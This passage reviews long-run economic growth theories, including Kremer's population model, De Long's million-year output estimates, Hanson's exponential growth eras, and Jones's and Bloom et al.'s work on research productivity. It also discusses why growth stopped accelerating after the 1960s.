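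The constant Kremer needs is also about six times the one from his regressions. At that value, the population of Eurasia and Africa in 1500 would have been growing by 1.4 percent a year and would have become infinite in the 1570s, whereas his own table has the world growing at 0.25 percent. The equation is so close to diverging that lowering the constant by 1 percent cuts the predicted density in 1500 from 4.85 to about 1.9. Kremer acknowledges the discrepancy and the sensitivity, and is surprised that such a crude model comes as close as it does. The numbers are better evidence that population size had some effect on growth than that growth was proportional to size.

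Tasmania and mainland Australia are the most informative pair because neither had farming, so Diamond's point about crops can't explain the gap between them. Tasmania also had the better climate, as more than half of the mainland is desert. Yet Tasmanians ended up with fewer tools. They lost at least one kind, since archaeologists have found that earlier Tasmanians made tools out of bone, though they probably also invented a crude boat about 4,000 years ago. It is less clear which place was more densely populated, because estimates for Tasmania range from below the mainland's density to nearly three times as high.

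## World output over a million years, and history as a few separate eras, 1998 to 2000

Kremer tested his theory on population because nobody had estimated world output over a comparable span. In 1998, De Long estimated it from one million BCE to 2000. Using his estimates, Johansen and Sornette concluded in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2000) that output, like population, had grown faster than exponentially for most of history. Hanson used the same estimates but found a few long eras of steady growth, with rapid changes between them.

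### Incomes inferred from population growth

De Long took his population figures from Kremer. For income per person he used estimates for 1820 to 1992 by the economic historian Angus Maddison, in 1990 dollars adjusted for what money buys in different countries. He then plotted the growth rate of world population against Maddison's incomes. From the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War the two rose together, and each extra percentage point of population growth went with $1,165 more income per person. A Malthusian would expect this, so De Long used the relation in reverse to work out earlier incomes from population growth. His figures up to 1650 follow the formula

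income per person = $340 + $1,165 × population growth (in percent per year)

Around 1000 BCE, for example, the population grew by about 0.112 percent a year, averaged over three neighbouring periods. Multiplying 0.112 by $1,165 gives about $131, and adding $340 gives the $471 in his table.

| Year | Population (millions) | Income per person | World output (billions) | World output with new goods (billions) |
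| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000,000 BCE | 0.125 | $340 | $0.04 | $0.01 |
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | $344 | $1.4 | $0.37 |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | $471 | $24 | $6.4 |
| 1 CE | 170 | $404 | $69 | $19 |
| 1000 | 265 | $494 | $131 | $35 |
| 1500 | 425 | $512 | $218 | $59 |
| 1800 | 900 | $722 | $650 | $175 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | $1,263 | $2,052 | $1,103 |
| 2000 | 6,272 | $6,103 | $38,282 | $41,017 |

Of the 56 dates in De Long's full table, 38 come before 1820, and he inferred the incomes for all 38. Those up to 1650 come from the formula, while those for 1700, 1750 and 1800 rise by equal percentages towards the 1850 figure. The value for 2000 is a projection. Some of the incomes he used to fit the line are also guesses, since Roodman found that De Long had filled gaps at 1800, 1850, 1875 and several other dates.

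The ancient population figures are estimates too. De Long remarks that the compilers mostly agree, which doesn't make them right. Roodman attributes the agreement partly to their copying and adjusting earlier figures. One compiler, Blaxter, put the population in 5000 BCE at about 40 million, eight times the usual estimate. If he was right, population rose tenfold in the five thousand years before that date and by only a quarter in the next four thousand. That would fit neither a steady growth rate during the farming era nor a gradually rising one.

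De Long's reason for believing that early incomes were low doesn't depend on the formula. In Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), a reprint of the paper with some additions, he infers it from population growth. European settlers in the Americas, who had plenty of land and food, doubled their numbers roughly every generation. World population grew by only 0.07 percent a year between 5000 BCE and 1345, so most people must have been short of resources. Skeletons support this inference, since men in preindustrial farming societies averaged about 63 inches tall, compared with 69 today.

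The same skeletons are hard to reconcile with the details of the series, because men before farming also averaged 69 inches. De Long's formula puts foragers' income at about $340 a year, lower than at almost every later date, because their population hardly grew. Judging by height, they ate better than the farmers of 800 BCE, whose income the formula puts at $530.

The formula also gives a low income whenever population grows slowly, even if disease is the cause. The lowest income in the series is $331, in 1300. The averaging for that date includes the decades of the Black Death, when world population fell, although historians think the survivors in Europe became richer. Maddison later published his own estimates for the period before 1820, and Roodman compared them with De Long's. In Maddison's estimates, income falls slightly from $467 in the year 1 to $453 in 1000, then rises to $566 by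 1500, whereas De Long's put most of the rise in the first thousand years.

These errors matter less for total output than for living standards. From one million BCE to 1650, De Long's estimates of income per person stay between $331 and $556, while population grows more than 4,000-fold. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), from What We Owe the Future, found that only De Long's and Maddison's attempts at a long-run series for the world economy came close to best practice.

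### The correction for new kinds of goods

The last column of the table contains De Long's preferred figures. Ordinary statistics value past output at recent prices and leave out the benefit of new kinds of goods, such as antibiotics or telephones. De Long says he would be extremely unhappy with his current income if he could spend it only on goods available before 1800. He estimates that about three quarters of world spending goes on kinds of goods invented since then. The number of kinds has therefore roughly quadrupled, and in some growth models the benefit to consumers is proportional to that number. So he multiplied growth in income since 1800 by an extra factor of four, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary. He also published the series without this adjustment, for readers who disagreed with it.

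The correction multiplies output by four over the two centuries after 1800, which adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth in that period and nothing before it. In De Long's figures, output grew by 0.6 percent a year between 1750 and 1800. Over the next fifty years it grew by 0.7 percent a year without the correction and 1.4 percent with it. The correction therefore turns a small rise in the growth rate into a doubling, at a date that De Long chose. Roodman rejects the correction partly because the quality and variety of goods also improved between 800 and 1800, and nobody knows by how much.

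The choice of series affects the argument about eras. AI Impacts used the uncorrected series when it found that growth rose with the size of the economy, while Hanson used the corrected one, which made the industrial revolution look more abrupt. The correction also shortens the doubling time of output between 1950 and 2000 from about 18 years to 15.

### Hanson's eras

A growth era is a long period with its own roughly constant growth rate. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he revised until the end of 2000, calls it a growth mode. Historians had long divided the past into foraging, farming and industry, but Hanson knew of nobody who had fitted such a sequence to data on world output. His simplest model adds up several exponential terms:

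Y = c₁ × 2^(t/D₁) + c₂ × 2^(t/D₂) + ...

Each D is the doubling time of an era, and each c sets the size of that era's term at a given date. A slow-growing term can dominate for a very long time if it starts out large enough, but a faster one eventually overtakes it, and the whole economy then grows at close to the faster rate.

Hanson needed four terms to get a good fit. One of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, has no obvious historical meaning. He thought it was needed only because simply adding the terms together made the industrial revolution too sudden. His preferred model has three terms and adjustable transitions between them.

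| Era | Doubling time, plain sum | Became largest, plain sum | Doubling time, preferred model | Became largest, preferred model | Doublings of output, preferred model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 8.9 |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 | over 9.2 |

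In the preferred model, world output grew about 250 times as fast in the farming era as in the foraging era, and it has grown about 140 times as fast in the industrial era as in the farming era. For comparison, Hanson adds an earlier era, in which the largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years over the past 550 million years, or about 16 times in all. He concedes that this isn't growth of output.

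The population data for the foraging era are too sparse to show whether growth was steady or gradually sped up. Hanson replaced De Long's oldest figures with two newer ones, about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BCE. Roodman traced the half million to a paper whose author multiplied an inhabited area of 34.5 million square kilometres by 0.28 people per square kilometre. The product is actually 9.65 million, more than twice the population of 10,000 BCE, and the author readily accepted that the paper probably contained an error. The figures Hanson discarded were speculations from 1960. They imply that the population's doubling time shrank from about 230,000 years to 160,000 and then 60,000 before farming began, which looks more like gradual acceleration than steady growth.

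### Sharp and gradual transitions

To let the speed of a transition vary, Hanson borrowed a formula that economists use for inputs that can partly replace each other, called constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the contribution of the old era, y is that of the new one, and a controls how sharply the new era takes over. If a is 1, the formula is a plain sum. The growth rate of the whole economy is a weighted average of the two eras' rates:

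g = (1 − w) × g(old) + w × g(new), with w = y^a / (x^a + y^a)

When a is large, w jumps from nearly 0 to nearly 1 as soon as y overtakes x. When a is close to 0, w rises slowly even while y grows much faster than x.

Hanson estimates *a* at 2.4 for the arrival of farming. At that value, the weight on farming rises from 10 to 90 percent in about 2,400 years, or fewer than three doublings at the farming rate. He attributes this to farmers and hunters competing for the same land and labour. He estimates *a* at 0.094 for the arrival of industry, and the weight on industry takes about 430 years to make the same rise, or 68 doublings at the industrial rate. He suggests that industry and farming helped each other, since better farming freed workers for factories and factories made better farm tools.

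The industrial transition is gradual in this model. It began around 1800 and is now only about half complete. The growth rate rises smoothly from 0.13 percent in 1500 to 0.5 percent in 1700, 2.5 percent in 1900 and 5 percent in 2000. Growth rates also rise continuously under hyperbolic growth, so the past five centuries do little to distinguish Hanson's account from it.

The two versions of Hanson's model differ in their forecasts. In the preferred version, growth should keep rising towards 11 percent a year, at which output doubles every 6.3 years. Hanson (2004), in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, still held that the economy was slowly approaching a doubling time of about six years. The preferred version puts growth at about 5.5 percent in 2020, while the plain sum puts it at a steady 4.6 percent. In Roodman's series, world output grew by 3.7 percent a year from 2000 to 2019, or about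 4.4 percent with De Long's allowance for new goods, which is closer to the plain sum's figure.

### How well the eras fit

Hanson reports an average error of 1.8 percent for the plain sum, 1.7 percent for the preferred model and 10 percent for the best hyperbola, which goes to infinity in 2004. These are probably averages of squared errors in logarithms, because the gaps between the models and the data are much larger. For example, De Long's output rises by 13 percent between the years 1 and 600, whereas a doubling time of about 900 years would give a rise of nearly 60 percent. If so, the typical error is about 13 percent for the first two models and 32 percent for the hyperbola.

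The eras model is more flexible than a simple hyperbola. It requires eight numbers, whether it uses four exponential terms or three terms with two adjustable transitions, while the hyperbola requires three. Five extra numbers would hardly explain so large an improvement if the 54 data points were independent, but they are far from independent, since output stays above or below Hanson's curve for centuries at a time. The hyperbola also had to fit the late twentieth century, when growth was no longer accelerating, so part of its error comes from the recent slowdown and has no bearing on the ancient record. In 2020, Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does economic history point toward a singularity* reopened the argument over which account fits better. In a comment on the essay, Roodman lists Hanson's paper among the many that don't measure quality of fit systematically.

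### A staircase or a ramp

Across several eras, the two accounts look alike. In Hanson's preferred model, output doubled 7.6 times during the farming era, and the growth rate doubled 7.2 times in the transition to the industrial era. For the previous pair of eras, the numbers are 8.9 and 7.9. On a hyperbola with a scale exponent of about 0.9, the growth rate would rise by about the same amounts for the same increases in output. The accounts differ within each era, where the growth rate is constant in Hanson's model but keeps rising with output on a hyperbola.

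Farming is the best era to examine, since it lasted thousands of years and has more data than foraging. In the table below, the middle column uses Hanson's parameters. The last column uses a growth rate that rises with the square root of output (B = 0.5) and matches De Long's figures for 1500 to 1800.

| Years | Growth per year, De Long's series | Hanson's eras | Hyperbola, B = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
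| 5000 to 4000 BCE | 0.04% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| 4000 to 3000 BCE | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.04% |
| 3000 to 2000 BCE | 0.06% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| 2000 to 1000 BCE | 0.07% | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| 1000 BCE to 1 CE | 0.11% | 0.08% | 0.12% |
| 1 to 1000 | 0.06% | 0.08% | 0.19% |
| 1000 to 1500 | 0.10% | 0.09% | 0.25% |
| 1500 to 1800 | 0.36% | 0.41% | 0.37% |

Between 4000 BCE and 1500, output grew 76-fold, yet its growth rate stayed between 0.06 and 0.11 percent. Under the square-root rule, that rate should have risen almost ninefold. Hanson's column is much closer, as expected, since he fitted his parameters to this series. A defender of the hyperbola could point out that growth rose until the year 1, and attribute the lack of a further rise over the next millennium to plagues and collapsing empires. The farming era still looks flatter in these numbers than a hyperbola allows, but the numbers are based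 on the population guesses that De Long started with.

The accounts also differ on what comes before an acceleration. If Hanson is right, each new era starts as a small sector that already grows at about its eventual rate, long before anyone could notice it in total output. Hyperbolic growth doesn't require such a sector. Farming populations seem to have grown exponentially for several millennia before 5000 BCE. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. Hanson takes this as weak evidence that the industrial era is based on networks of specialists who share knowledge. Such sectors are hard to use for forecasting because many things grow quickly for a while, and nearly all of them, as Hanson says, slow down when the size of the rest of the economy limits them.

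Hanson's equation does not explain why a new era begins. Taken literally, it implies that all the eras were present from the start, which Roodman points out would put the seeds of industry among our ape-like ancestors. Halving the industrial term every 6.3 years back from 2020 makes it about 10⁴⁹ times smaller in the year 1000, far too small to correspond to any real activity. Hanson therefore considers other causes. An era might become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Or people might discover new ways of growing by chance, with more attempts in a larger economy. In either case, size would speed up growth through rare jumps. Evidence for separate eras therefore counts against smooth acceleration much more than it counts against the idea that size speeds up growth.

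### Forecasting the next era

Hanson then estimated when another jump might come. He assumed that past eras are a fair sample of future ones, both in how many times output doubles before the next era begins and in how much faster that era grows. In his preferred model, the doubling time shrank by a factor of roughly 150 to 250 at each change of era, including the change from brain growth to foraging. A similar change from the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 330 weeks, would make output double every one to two and a half weeks.

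| Model and assumption | Sample dates for the next era | Its doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sum, output doubles as often as in an earlier era | 1963, 2032, 2066, 2162 | 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years |
| Preferred model, same assumption | 1976, 1996, 2072 | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks |
| Preferred model, industry's own term doubles as often as an earlier era's term did | 2067, 2075, 2120 | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks |

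The latest date in each row comes from brain growth. Three of the dates had already passed when Hanson revised the paper in 2000, including the two that the preferred model derives from foraging and farming under its first assumption. He concluded that the world economy would probably change dramatically within a century, and might then double in as little as two weeks. In one illustration, the new era noticeably raises the growth rate in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

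Hanson's estimates varied widely. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), a short message from June of that year, he expected the transition within about 50 years and a doubling time between one month and four years. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998), from the same month, he used the supply of investment capital instead of past eras and got a date about 150 years away.

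He called the cluster around two weeks remarkably precise, but three cases are too few to support that. If the next speed-up comes from the same distribution as the previous three, it has only an even chance of falling between the smallest and the largest of them. Leaving out brain size reduces the cases to two and the chance to one in three. The plain sum fits history almost as well and allows a doubling time of four years, about 160 times as long as the shortest in the table.

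Hanson tested his method using only data up to 1900. The plain sum came close, predicting that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, when it grew 37-fold. The preferred model predicted 22-fold growth because it dated the dominance of industry to about 2060 instead of 2020, though its industrial doubling time was almost the same. But industrial growth was well under way by 1900, so the test shows that the model could extend a transition already present in the data, not that anyone could have predicted the industrial era from what came before.

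A harder test uses only the parameters for brains, foraging and farming, as if the record stopped in 1700. Dividing the farming doubling time by the earlier speed-up factors predicts an industrial doubling time of roughly four to six years, close to Hanson's 6.3. But if farming had to double output as many times as foraging did, industry would not take over until after 3200, some twelve centuries late. The length of an era is very hard to predict from one or two earlier ones, even if the speed-ups happen to be similar.

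Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* accepts Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable best guess, but sees no very strong reason for eras to follow a pattern in their timing or speed. A continuous hyperbola makes a firmer prediction because the size of the economy determines its growth rate at every moment, so it was easier to refute when growth stopped accelerating. The account of separate eras allows the growth rate to stay flat for as long as the current era lasts, which makes it consistent with almost any delay before the next acceleration.

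Hanson later moved the date back. He still expected a much faster era, but no longer by the middle of this century. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that AI was probably at least a century away and perhaps several. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he gave 2150 as a likely date for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and expected "astronomical" economic growth once it arrived.

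Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* adds a reason to expect something worse than delay. He thinks world population may peak in about thirty years and then decline because of low fertility. He expects the rate of innovation to fall in proportion to the shrinking economy, so innovation would stop, perhaps for centuries, unless cheap human-level AI arrived in time to replace the missing people. Hanson is the main proponent of separate eras, but his forecast for the coming decades relies on the link between size and innovation that Kremer had built into his model.

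## Why growth stopped accelerating in the twentieth century

Growth in both world population and world output peaked in the 1960s. *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) dates the peak in population growth to 1963, at over 2 percent a year, five years earlier than in Roodman's series. StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) puts population growth at 0.83 percent in 2026, based on United Nations projections.

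Growth in income per person also accelerated until the 1960s. Jones (1999) collects figures in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* showing that income per person grew by 0.17 percent a year from 1750 to 1850, 0.88 percent over the next century and 2.20 percent from 1950 to 1990. The table below adds his growth rates for single decades to Kremer's for population. The last three rows subtract population growth from the International Monetary Fund's figures for growth in total output, as reported in The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

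| Period | Population growth | Growth of income per person | Growth of world output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1960s | 2.0% | 3.1% | 5.1% |
| 1970s | 1.9% | 2.1% | 4.0% |
| 1980s | 1.8% | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| 2025 | 0.8% | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 0.8% | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| 2027 (forecast) | 0.8% | 2.6% | 3.4% |

The rows come from different series, so small differences between them mean little. Output growth fell by about 1.6 percentage points between the 1960s and 2025, and slower population growth accounts for roughly three quarters of the fall. Income per person grew almost as fast in 2025 as in the 1960s, partly because poorer countries were still catching up.

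In the leading economies, income per person has grown at a nearly constant rate for much longer. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, puts this rate for the United States at 1.75 percent a year from 1870 to 1929 and 1.95 percent from 1950 to 1994. Within the later period, it slowed from 2.20 percent in the 1950s and 1960s to 1.74 percent after 1970. The IMF expects total American output to grow by 2.3 percent in both 2026 and 2027, which is near 2 percent per person because the population is growing slowly.

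If growth were hyperbolic with a scale exponent of 0.5, the growth rate would rise with the square root of output. Fifty years of growth at 3.5 percent a year multiplied output by 5.6, so the growth rate should have risen 2.4 times, from 4 percent in the 1970s to more than 9 percent now. Roodman's model also fits recent decades badly.

### Could the statistics be hiding the acceleration?

De Long's correction for new goods assumes that official statistics understate growth. In Jones's example, measured American income per person rose perhaps tenfold over 125 years, but if the statistics missed one percentage point of growth a year, the true increase would be more than thirtyfold.

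However, a constant error can't hide an acceleration, because correcting it raises every decade's growth rate by the same amount. For the world to have stayed on the hyperbola, the statistics would have to understate annual growth by almost nothing in the 1970s and by about six percentage points now, whereas De Long's correction is 0.7 points.

In 2017 the economist Chad Syverson tested a more modest version of the argument, that free digital services explain the weak productivity growth of the past two decades. He found that productivity growth had slowed in dozens of countries, and that the size of the slowdown was unrelated to how much information technology a country produced or used. In any case, mismeasured prices can't explain the slowdown in population growth, which is measured by counting people.

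### More researchers and the same growth

In Romer's 1990 model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers, just as it is proportional to population in Kremer's model. Doubling the number of researchers therefore permanently doubles the growth rate, which economists call a scale effect.

Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected that the industrialised countries had employed more and more researchers without growth speeding up. Alwyn Young started from the same puzzle in *Growth Without Scale Effects*, which describes how larger markets in the rich countries after the Second World War led to more research but stagnant or falling growth rates.

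Later figures strengthen the objection. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate that American research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s. Under Romer's equation, productivity growth of even 1 percent a year in the 1930s would have risen to 23 percent, but productivity growth has fallen somewhat.

Jones kept Romer's view that growth comes from people looking for ideas, but changed the equation to

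dA/dt = q × S^ψ × A^φ

where A is the level of technology and S is the number of researchers. This is Kremer's general research equation with researchers in place of the whole population, so ψ again allows for duplicated work and φ for ideas getting harder to find. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology:

g = q × S^ψ / A^(1−φ)

Better technology raises the denominator, which slows growth, and more researchers raise the numerator, which speeds it up. Growth is steady only when the two rise at the same rate. The numerator grows at ψ times the growth rate of researchers, and the denominator at (1−φ) times g, so

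g = ψ × (growth rate of S) / (1 − φ)

Suppose ψ is 3/4 and φ is 1/2. If the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year, technology improves by 1.5 percent a year. This rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, not on how many there are. Since researchers can't outnumber people, their number can't grow faster than the population forever, so long-run growth depends on population growth. Economists call the model semi-endogenous because research produces the growth, but population growth, which the model takes as given, determines its long-run rate.

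In this model, size affects how advanced technology becomes, but not its long-run growth rate. Doubling the number of researchers once makes technology improve faster for a while. Progress then makes further ideas harder to find, and the growth rate gradually returns to its earlier value. With the numbers above, technology ends up 2.8 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been. Jones (1998) notes in *Growth*, a review of such models, that population size generally affects either the long-run growth rate or the long-run level of income. The end of acceleration is evidence that it affects the level of income.

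If the number of researchers stops growing, technology keeps improving, but its growth rate falls towards zero. With φ at 1/2 and growth starting at 2 percent a year, after a century technology would be four times as advanced and growing by 1 percent a year. After three centuries, growth would be half a percent a year.

### How hard are ideas to find?

Young and several others proposed another explanation for the missing acceleration, in which ideas need not be getting harder to find. A larger economy makes more kinds of products. If the number of products rises in proportion to the number of researchers, each product has as many researchers as before and improves at the same rate. Figures for the whole economy can't rule out this explanation, so Bloom and colleagues looked at individual products, diseases and firms.

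"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) measures research productivity as the growth rate of whatever the research improves, divided by the number of researchers. For the whole economy, it uses the growth of total factor productivity, which is the part of output growth that more labour and capital don't explain. It estimates the number of researchers by dividing spending on research, software and similar products by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. By this measure, research productivity has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s, because the number of researchers rose 23-fold while total factor productivity growth fell by less than half.

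| Case | Period | Change in research productivity per year | Years to halve | β |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 | 3.4 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 | 0.2 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 7 to 11 | 4.5 to 7.2 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | +1.3% to −3.4% | 21 at the faster decline | −0.9 to 2.5 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 | – |
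| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | −3.7% to −7.2% | 10 to 19 | – |
| Firms on the stock market | three decades | −4.5% to −14.5% | 5 to 15 | 0.9 to 1.8 |

The ranges come from different ways of measuring research effort or results. For heart disease, for example, the authors counted either publications or clinical trials. Research productivity rose in only one case in their summary, a version of the cotton estimate. The best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Maintaining that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) kept this figure in the published version.

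The last column, β, shows how fast ideas get harder to find, measured by how much research productivity falls for each percent of progress. It corresponds to 1 − φ in Jones's equation when ψ is 1, so β is 0 in Romer's case. Chips have the lowest positive β in the table even though their research productivity fell quickly. Chip density grew by 35 percent a year while research productivity fell by 7 percent, so β is 7/35, or 0.2. Research productivity in chips fell so fast because companies put so many more people to work on them.

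For the whole economy, a β of 3.4 means that the number of researchers has to grow 3.4 times as fast as productivity. Research effort grew by 4.3 percent a year, twice the peak growth rate of world population. Growth has therefore stayed steady because a rising share of resources has gone into research, and that share can't rise forever. If the number of researchers had grown only as fast as world population does today, then at that ratio productivity would have grown by about a quarter of a percent a year.

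The word "harder" in the paper's title is open to dispute. An essay published by the OECD points out that American corn yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre per year between 1980 and 2008, while the amount of agricultural research stayed roughly constant. One could therefore say that ideas were no harder to find. But yields rose from about 100 bushels to 150, so the growth rate fell from 1.5 percent to 1 percent, and Bloom and colleagues count this as a fall in research productivity. They admit that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. The growth rate is the right measure for judging whether size speeds up growth, and a constant gain in bushels corresponds to φ = 0.

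*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) is the main recent challenge to the view that ideas are getting harder to find. It links patents to confidential census records of American firms from 1977 to 2021, and examines separately how research leads to patents and how patents lead to growth. Patents per dollar of research rose. When a firm increased its research spending by 10 percent, its patents went up by about 2.6 percent at the start of the period and 4.8 percent near the end. Patent growth also went with larger gains in sales per worker over time. A firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster had sales per worker growing 1.2 points faster in the late 1970s and 3.7 points faster in the 2010s. The growth that patents don't account for declined after the early 2000s, which might reflect changes in competition or regulation, or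 firms learning less from each other. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* similarly suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell.

These results conflict with Jones's model less than the papers' titles suggest. If each patent adds the same amount to technology, patents per researcher are proportional to A^φ, while research productivity as Bloom and colleagues define it is proportional to A^(φ−1). If φ is 1/2 and technology doubles, patents per researcher rise by 41 percent and research productivity falls by 29 percent, so both papers could be right.

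They can't both be right about the size of the effect if patents are a good measure of ideas. A β of 3.4 implies a φ of −2.4, in which case patents per researcher should have fallen steeply. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas and that their estimates don't establish causes. If they are right that other forces have been holding back growth, β is lower than 3.4 and the outlook for growth is somewhat better. But Jones's 1995 objection also holds in their data. Research spending tripled, while the growth predicted from patents stayed between 1 and 4 percentage points per five-year period, with no upward trend.

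### When richer parents stopped having more children

If ideas were already getting harder to find in ancient times, something must have more than offset this until the twentieth century. In a Malthusian economy, that was population growth. With Kremer's numbers, doubling technology made the population eight times as large. If ψ = 3/4 and φ = 1/2, as before, and the number of inventors is proportional to population, each 1 percent improvement in technology raised technology's growth rate by 2.25 percent through the extra people and lowered it by 0.5 percent because ideas got harder to find. The net effect was positive, so growth accelerated. If population no longer responds to technology, only the 0.5 percent reduction remains.

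In his 1999 paper, published in a journal in 2001, Jones built a model in which parents' choices make population growth first rise and then fall with income, a pattern Kremer had assumed. Parents in the model divide their time between work and raising children. While they are very poor, they work mostly to stay alive, so a higher wage frees time and they have more children. Once their wage is high compared with the cost of subsistence, further raises mean giving up more income for each hour spent on children, and they have fewer. Death rates fall throughout. Jones chose the strength of these effects to fit the following figures.

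| Income per person (1990 dollars) | Population growth per year | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 0 | rough guess for a Malthusian economy |
| 948 | 0.8% | world, 1875–1900 |
| 2,792 | 2.0% | world, 1960s |
| 4,533 | 1.8% | world, 1980s |
| 20,000 | 0.7% | rough figure for the richest countries |
| 50,000 | 0 | guess |

Extra output leads to more people in the upper half of the table and fewer in the lower half. The world moved from the first pattern to the second in the 1960s.

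The economists Oded Galor and David Weil use education to explain the same change. In their model, a larger population also produces faster technological progress. While progress is slow, children can learn what they need by working beside their parents, and families use any extra income to have more children. Faster progress makes schooling more valuable, because educated people cope better with new methods. For a time income and population both rise quickly. Eventually the demand for education becomes strong enough that parents have fewer children and spend more on each. Those children are better educated, which keeps technology improving.

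In both models, as in Kremer's, population growth eventually brings about its own end. Births fall in response to rapid technological change in Galor and Weil's model and to high wages in Jones's. A country that became rich without changing its technology much, say by selling oil, should therefore see births fall earlier in Jones's model than in Galor and Weil's. Jones also points out that Galor and Weil's model explains the demographic transition entirely through fertility, since technology has no effect on death rates in it, although falling death rates were the first stage of the actual transition.

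Once higher output no longer led to more people, it could still lead to more capital, but adding machines without new ideas brings diminishing returns. If capital's share of income is a third, doubling the machines with the same workers and technology raises output by only 26 percent, so saving a constant share of output can't keep doubling the machines. Capital does amplify the effect of new ideas, since each 1 percent improvement in total factor productivity eventually raises output per person by 1.5 percent.

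Output also pays for research, but researchers' wages rise along with everyone else's. A country that spends 3 percent of its income on scientists' salaries therefore employs about the same fraction of its people as scientists however rich it gets. As a result, capital and ideas produced steady rather than accelerating growth. This constraint would no longer hold if machines, such as AI systems, could do the research.

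### People, past knowledge and property rights

Jones's paper also measures how much of the long acceleration came from population. His simulated world starts in 25,000 BCE with 3.34 million people, who take several hundred years to come up with one new idea. By the twentieth century, the world produces about 110,000 times as many ideas per year. Jones splits this increase into three factors.

| Source of the increase | 25,000 BCE to the 20th century | 1500–1900 to the 20th century |
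| --- | --- | --- |
| More people | 108 | 2.8 |
| Past knowledge making research easier | 4 | 1.6 |
| Better rewards for inventors ("property rights") | 245 | 6.3 |

World population in 1900 was nearly 500 times that of 25,000 BCE, but Jones assumes so much duplication (ψ = 3/4) that this counts as only a 108-fold increase. The last row is the share of output that goes to inventors through patents, prizes or patrons, which in the model equals the share of people who work on new ideas. Before 1900, people and property rights contributed about equally. In the twentieth century property rights dominated, and if they had stayed at their nineteenth-century level, the industrial revolution would have arrived more than 300 years later.

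If this split is right, size explains less than half of the acceleration, even on a logarithmic scale. But Jones didn't measure property rights. He set their twentieth-century value at 5 percent of output, then chose the value for each earlier period so that the simulated population would match Kremer's figures. The factor of 245 therefore includes schools, printing, scientific method and everything else that made people more inventive, apart from their numbers and their stock of knowledge. The changes in the share are also hard to believe as a history of property rights. It is zero for the seventeenth century, 0.9 percent for the eighteenth and 0.4 percent for the nineteenth, when many countries were adopting patent laws. It falls to zero in the seventeenth century because wars held population down, and the model can reproduce this only by stopping invention and lowering productivity.

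The model produces some kind of industrial revolution even without these adjustments. With the share fixed at 0.5 percent throughout, income still stays flat for thousands of years and then takes off, although population comes out too high. Jones concludes that something like an industrial revolution was inevitable, at least for the parameter values he considers, but that it could have happened at a different time.

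The model's main weakness is its timing. In the version with adjustments, population growth peaks in 2025 and growth of income per person around 2125, but both peaked in the 1960s. World population levels off at just over 25 billion in the model, whereas the UN (2024) expects it to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Births have fallen much faster than Jones's model predicts from rising income alone.

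### Interruption, end or peak

In his 2019 essay *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued that the economy followed a hyperbolic path until about 1960 and left it when greater wealth no longer led to more people. Kremer and Jones give the same explanation, and the date is about right for world totals.

Growth in the technologically leading countries stopped accelerating decades before 1960. American income per person grew almost as fast between 1870 and 1929 as it did after 1950. The United States was the country closest to the technological frontier, so its growth should have sped up if the frontier had been accelerating until 1960. World output kept accelerating for several more decades partly because other countries adopted existing technology, and partly because death rates fell in poor countries before birth rates did. Both processes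 could raise world growth only for a limited time, whatever the effect of size on invention. So part of the acceleration in the last decades before 1960 was probably due to catching up, and growth would have slowed afterwards even if birth rates had stayed high.

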